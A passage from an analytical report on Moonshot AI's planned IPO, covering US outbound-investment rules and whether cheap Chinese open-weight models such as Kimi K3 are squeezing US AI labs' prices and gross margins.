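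SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, is a better guide to what the stricter investment list would do. The US Treasury added the company to that list on 10 December 2021, during its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime postponed the sale, reopened it without American investors and listed before the end of the month, raising about $740 million, roughly what it had planned. Moonshot's offering would be at least four times that size, so American orders would be harder to replace. But SenseTime's case suggests that being put on the list would delay Moonshot's IPO and perhaps lower its price, rather than stop it.

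### For and against closing the gap

The best argument for closing the gap is consistency. If $100 million from an American fund is dangerous when Moonshot receives it in September, it is hard to see why a stock listing would make it harmless in March. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, made a broader case in a statement quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. He said Americans' savings had long helped strengthen China's economy and armed forces.

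Congress could deal with much of this through a narrow ban that stops Americans from buying new shares directly from a covered company but lets them trade existing ones. That would cut off the American money that reaches the lab without forcing every index fund to sell its holdings.

The main objection is that other investors' money would replace American money. *US lawmakers seek national security probe of Chinese chip giant CXMT* (Franey, 2026) reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker, raised $8.6 billion in Shanghai in July, six weeks after the Pentagon designated it a Chinese military company. The $8.6 billion is more than the top of Moonshot's fundraising range. In September, Moonshot was itself considering a Shanghai listing, which Semafor linked partly to its need for cash. If Americans would have bought a fifth of a $5 billion offering, Moonshot would have to raise that $1 billion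 elsewhere, which would have been easy in the market of early 2026.

Raising money without American buyers might be harder in 2027, because MiniMax's shares have fallen a long way, several other labs want to list, and The Bamboo Works describes domestic capital as a much smaller pool than foreign funding. Losing those buyers would then hurt Moonshot's price more than it hurt SenseTime's, but Moonshot could still raise the same cash by selling more of the company. At a $25 billion valuation, it would have to sell about 17 per cent instead of 9 per cent to raise $5 billion.

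Opponents can also point to the returns American investors would give up, but these are uncertain. Buyers in Z.ai's IPO did very well, while those who bought MiniMax at its peak lost most of their money. The argument that investors give the US useful insight into Chinese labs is weaker still for listed companies, since anyone can read a prospectus. It applies better to private investors with access to the board, but existing rules already keep out most new investors of that kind.

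A ban on American purchases would probably have modest effects, raising Moonshot's cost of capital and delaying its listing. Limits on chips affect the company more, because it has no equally good substitute for the restricted chips.

### Who has proposed it

President Trump's America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 2025 listed publicly traded securities among the investments in China that his administration would consider restricting. But in December 2025, Treasury guidance made it easier for Americans to buy shares in Chinese IPOs, and Congress kept the exception for publicly traded securities in the COINS Act.

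The Act did tighten one part of the system by requiring Americans to sell what they own in companies on the military-industrial list, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The government can therefore close the gap for a single company by adding it to the list, without changing the exception for the others.

Some lawmakers have put pressure on the banks instead. In August Moolenaar told JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to withdraw from the Hong Kong IPO of Shein, the fast-fashion company. His main complaint was forced labour, but he also accused the banks of helping the Chinese Communist Party attract outside money, according to IANS's *US lawmaker targets banks over Shein IPO* (2026). The second complaint would also apply to Moonshot's listing, which Goldman is reportedly working on, but Moolenaar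 does not appear to have made a similar demand about it. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on Chinese AI, which his House Select Committee on China published with the House homeland security committee in November, concentrated on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

No bill aimed at American purchases in Moonshot's IPO appears to have been introduced by early December. The regulations due in March could still affect the sale. Skadden notes that under the COINS Act the Treasury may publish a list of Chinese companies covered by the investment rules. Naming Moonshot would remove any doubt that the rules apply to it, but Americans could still buy its listed shares while the exception remained in force.

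## Whether cheap open-weight models squeeze US labs' margins

Commentators also took the filing as bad news for the American labs that Moonshot competes with. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chinese open-weight models are good enough for much of the work that companies pay AI to do.
2. They cost less than American models.
3. Customers can switch easily.
4. US labs must therefore cut their prices or lose sales.
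5. Their gross margins then fall.

The first step holds for some kinds of work. In October, K3.1 Pro was about level with the best US models on coding but well behind them on science.

The worry is older than K3. In June, Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". The article, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), also includes an AI consultant's second-hand account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Companies with bills anywhere near that size have an obvious reason to look for alternatives. After K3's launch, Gordon (2026) argued in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that Chinese models had become cheap and good enough for US start-ups and Fortune 500 companies to use them to control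 their AI budgets.

### The share falls of July

Investors reacted the day after the launch, Friday 17 July. Gordon reported these falls (the US figures are from early afternoon in New York):

| Company or index | Fall |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Almost 30 per cent |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | 9.0 per cent |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | 7 per cent |
| Meta | Over 2.4 per cent |
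| Nvidia | 1.2 per cent |
| Nasdaq 100 | 1.0 per cent |

These falls are weak evidence about US labs' margins. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so SoftBank's shares were the closest proxy for either. Shares in Z.ai, which also sells a cheap Chinese open-weight model, fell furthest. Investors apparently expected K3 to take customers from other Chinese labs first.

Chip shares fell for a different reason. Investors feared that American labs could no longer stay ahead by outspending their rivals on compute and might buy fewer chips. A sell-off in chip shares had also begun before K3 appeared, and TSMC fell even though it had just reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit.

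Gordon's later magazine article gives a much larger figure, a loss of almost $600 billion in Nvidia's value. A 1.2 per cent fall would equal that only if Nvidia had been worth about $50 trillion, so the figure must cover a longer period or be a mistake.

### Price per token

K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for K2.6's output. The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* compares K3's pricing with that of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and takes it as a sign that Moonshot thought it could charge more than other Chinese labs.

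Moonshot then cut its prices by a third for K3.1 Pro, to $2 and $10. These are the prices for a million tokens of output:

| Model | Developer | Output price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $10 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.87 |
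| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | $0.27 |

K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol for both input and output, as Willison noted on the day K3.1 Pro came out. OpenAI's model was already on sale, so Moonshot came down to an American price. The price gap between Moonshot and DeepSeek is far wider than the one between Moonshot and Anthropic. The claim that Chinese models are a fraction of the price of American ones applies mostly to DeepSeek.

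### Cost per task

Customers care about the price of a finished job, which depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token. Suppose a programming job requires a model to read 1 million tokens and write 200,000. K3.1 Pro costs $2 for the reading and $2 for the writing, or $4 in all. Opus 5.5 costs $8 for the same number of tokens. If K3.1 Pro needs twice as many tokens to finish the job, it also costs $8.

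Output makes up more of the cost than this example suggests, because an agent rereads the same files and repeated input is cheaper. Franzen lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for text that Moonshot's servers have already processed and stored, a tenth of the normal input price. If 900,000 of the million input tokens are repeats, input costs $0.38 and the whole job costs $2.38. Output accounts for the other $2.00, so a wordy model soon loses its price advantage.

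In July Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index:

| Model | Cost per task | Compared with K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 | 191 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 111 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | 100 per cent |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 | 34 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | 4 per cent |

K3 cost about half as much as an Anthropic model of similar ability, but was only 10 cents a task cheaper than an OpenAI model that scored slightly higher. K3 would have cost more if Moonshot hadn't made it more concise; it used 21 per cent fewer output tokens on these tests than K2.6.

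Two weeks after K3's launch, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash that threatens other labs' prices more than K3 does. It scored 50 on the index for about $0.028 a task, according to a chart that Willison described. K3 on its lowest effort setting scored no better and cost about ten times as much. A customer satisfied with a score of 50 would find both Moonshot and the US labs expensive.

These are averages over test tasks and leave out the cost of failure. If an engineer who earns $100 an hour spends six minutes repairing a bad answer, that adds $10, more than the model cost in any row of the table. A cheaper model saves a company money only where it makes few extra mistakes or the mistakes are easy to catch.

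### Whether customers switch

Switching can take almost no technical work. Many AI companies accept requests in the format OpenAI uses, and Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a command that works for any of them. He had to supply a different web address, key and model name.

OpenRouter, a marketplace, lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface, which makes it easier to switch between them. Gordon reports that Chinese models handled 57 per cent of the tokens that US firms used there during one week in July. In mid-July, the five most-used models on the site all came from Chinese companies.

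That figure overstates how much business US labs had lost. It counts tokens and not money. If a Chinese token cost a tenth as much as an American one on average, 57 per cent of the tokens would account for about 12 per cent of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to compare models and prices, and it doesn't see what companies buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. (An S-1 is the prospectus for a US share listing.)

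Named companies are better evidence, because they have described what they did:

- **Cursor** built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5. It had the weights already and could spend its money on further training.
- **Coinbase**, a cryptocurrency exchange, halved its AI spending, partly by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM models, according to its chief executive.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, gives Kimi what its chief technology officer calls "lower-level work".
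- **Airbnb** used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It later said that it used only a limited number of Chinese models, all of them open, through approved US providers.

Coinbase is the clearest example of the squeeze. If it had previously bought only American models, US labs lost more than half of its spending, since part of its remaining spending went to Moonshot and Z.ai. DoorDash and Airbnb seem instead to use cheap models for routine work, and they may still pay an American lab for everything difficult.

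Large companies can also find it harder to switch models than a developer on OpenRouter does, because they have to repeat security reviews, retrain staff and rework software they have tuned to one model. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, raises this objection in its analysis of Anthropic, and Anthropic's customer numbers are consistent with it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had 950 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 by the time of its prospectus. Many of these customers signed up while cheap Chinese alternatives were available.

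Anthropic depends heavily on a few buyers. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. At that size, even a difficult switch can save more than it costs, and a customer that is able to leave can demand a discount without switching.

### What a price cut does to a margin

If a lab sells a service for $10 and spends $4 providing it, its gross margin is 60 per cent. If a rival forces the price down to $5, the margin drops to 20 per cent and the gross profit on each sale falls from $6 to $1. The lab would have to sell six times as much to earn the same gross profit.

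If better chips and software meanwhile cut the cost to $2, the margin at the lower price is 60 per cent again. AI labs have been reducing their costs quickly, so falling prices don't prove that margins are falling.

Losing customers is different from cutting prices, although the argument treats them together. A lab that keeps its price at $10 and loses half of its customers still has a margin of about 60 per cent. But it has half as much gross profit to spend on research, and labs spend most of their money on research. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and spent $3.5 billion on providing its services. That left a gross profit of $2.2 billion, while it spent $8.6 billion on research and development. The figures come from shareholder documents that The Information obtained, as reported in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026).

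OpenAI's gross margin that quarter was 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. If it had cut all its prices by 20 per cent and usage had stayed the same, the margin would have fallen to 23 per cent. A 39 per cent cut would have eliminated its gross profit. OpenAI couldn't have matched DeepSeek's prices across its whole business, but it didn't need to, since many of its customers pay a monthly fee for ChatGPT rather than paying per token.

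PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter. It calculated that Anthropic needed between 40 and 50 per cent to justify the $965 billion valuation it had at the time, and that its fair value would fall by 70 to 81 per cent if the margin dropped below 35. With costs and usage unchanged, a price cut of about 14 per cent would reduce the margin to roughly that level. Shareholders could therefore lose a lot from a fairly modest squeeze, even if Anthropic's business survived it comfortably. By October, the expected valuation had roughly doubled.

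### What the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Both labs sold far more after K3's launch than before it:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Latest available gross margin | 39 per cent (first quarter) | About 44 per cent (second quarter, estimated) |
| Price of a million output tokens | $10 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | $20 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

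*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report for OpenAI's third-quarter figure. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion. The $20 billion difference appears to be a correction to earlier reports, not a loss of sales.

Anthropic's results are more informative because they come from a prospectus. In the second quarter it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. These figures don't directly give a gross margin, since the compute figure probably includes training and leaves out other costs of making a sale. Revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter, which began two weeks before K3 came out, after revenue had more than doubled in the second. Anthropic also went from an operating profit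 of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute during the quarter. Without that spending, Anthropic would have made a profit of more than $4 billion, although it might also have sold less or done less research. A lab that rents extra chips at short notice is more likely to have too much demand than too little, so the loss alone doesn't show that its margins are being squeezed.

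The slower growth is harder to explain. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. He says users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. This is one observer's opinion, and K3 could also have taken some sales. But businesses that left Claude for a better model probably switched to another expensive American one.

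New business can also make up for customers who leave or negotiate a discount. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion to $65 billion within months. That shows strong demand, but prices or margins could still have fallen.

The accounts so far show no sign that Chinese models had cut US labs' gross margins by the end of September, but they don't rule it out, because neither lab's latest gross margin figure covers the period after K3's launch. K3.1 Pro came out in late October, so it could affect only the fourth quarter.

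### How Moonshot charges for a model anyone can download

Open weights are supposed to push prices down because companies can host a model without paying to develop it. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement firm Larridin, told Gordon that the only costs that matter for such a host are "GPUs and energy", whereas Anthropic also has to recover its research spending.

Kimi K2's licence allowed anyone to host the model, and US companies such as Fireworks AI and Together AI did. Its main condition, quoted by Willison (2026), required a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

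Moonshot started charging with K3, and a host now needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million. That threshold counts the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, not only what it earns from Kimi, so a large cloud provider exceeds it before selling any K3 tokens. The technology blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that nearly every platform that resells models will exceed it.

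According to Sacra, the licence exempts companies that run K3 for their own staff and finished products with the model built in. A bank with enough chips can therefore run K3 without paying Moonshot. Few companies will do this because the model needs so much hardware, and those that rent the model from a cloud company pay Moonshot indirectly.

The 30 per cent revenue share that Moonshot sought from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August was in line with terms it had outlined to other major customers, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were then at an early stage. The Indian magazine Outlook Business says the two sides still had to settle the split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing is difficult because Moonshot can't see how much a copy of K3 is used on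 someone else's servers. Moonshot already had a revenue-sharing agreement with Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, but neither has disclosed the percentage.

Amazon was apparently the first of the three to agree, in September. No outlet appears to have reported a similar deal with Microsoft or Google by early December. Sacra treats the 30 per cent as a negotiating position, so the real figure may well be lower.

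A fee of that size would weaken the squeeze on US labs. Suppose a host spends $4 running the model for a customer and wants to keep 20 per cent of the price as gross profit. If the weights are free, it can charge $5. If it also has to pay Moonshot 30 per cent of the price, it must charge $8, because only half the price is left to cover the $4. An American lab selling at $10 would face much less pressure from a rival at $8 than from one at $5.

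Moonshot can't make its licence terms too strict, because DeepSeek and other labs also publish strong models, and hosts will prefer to promote those if their licences are looser.

### Chinese labs have costs too

Gordon writes that Chinese labs are willing to give up profit to win market share, and that cheaper electricity helps them keep prices down. But they pay for compute like everyone else, and Moonshot and its rivals were losing money before any price war with the US labs. MiniMax's shares fell more than 90 per cent, partly because of wider losses and tougher competition. Public investors may not subsidise low prices indefinitely.

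Moonshot and Z.ai have already raised their prices. Moonshot nearly quadrupled its output price between K2.6 and K3. A later cut brought K3.1 Pro down to $10, still two and a half times the price of K2.6.

A shortage of chips also limits how hard Moonshot can compete on price, as its July subscription pause showed. American cloud companies can get the chips that Moonshot can't, which is one reason the hosting deals matter. If Amazon can serve K3 to everyone who wants it, Moonshot's own compute no longer limits how many customers can use the model.

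### Buyers who want the best model, or one they trust

Fable 5 cost more than three times as much per output token as K3, and Anthropic kept it at the top of its range. For some work the price hardly matters. A law firm that bills hundreds of dollars an hour won't accept a worse analysis of a contract to save $5, and a company looking for a dangerous flaw in its software won't accept a worse search to save that much. US labs can probably keep charging high prices for this kind of work as long as they stay ahead on it.

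Buyers also have reasons to avoid a Chinese supplier. Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, and the US Treasury had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. Members of Congress are investigating how companies such as Airbnb and Cursor use Chinese models. Airbnb runs open models through US providers, which addresses the worry that data will end up in China. But the US government could still restrict the models themselves, and a company that had built its products on Kimi would then have to replace it quickly.

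US policy can also drive customers away from American models. In June, American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Fable and Mythos. A few days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and presented its open weights as something no government could withdraw. Buyers in Singapore or India may now see American models as the less dependable choice.

### American open-weight models

Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to the Chinese ones. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

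A model like that can take a lot of business from a better one. Suppose Opus costs $10 a task and Ergo $1. A company that gives 100 tasks to Opus pays $1,000. If it tries Ergo first, it pays $100, then another $350 to have Opus attempt the 35 tasks that Ergo failed. Its bill falls by 55 per cent, and Anthropic's sales to it fall by 65 per cent. This works only if the company can easily tell which tasks failed. Programmers often can, because they have automatic tests, but someone who asks for a market analysis usually can't.

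Nvidia is also reportedly developing open models. A Morningstar analyst argues in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* that Nvidia can offer them cheaply because it mainly wants to sell more chips, and that this could put pressure on Anthropic's prices. Amazon is in a similar position because it rents out computing power for Claude, K3 and Ergo, so it has less at stake than Anthropic in which one a customer picks. Even if Congress banned Chinese models, US labs would still have to compete with American companies that can give a model away and earn their money from the hardware.
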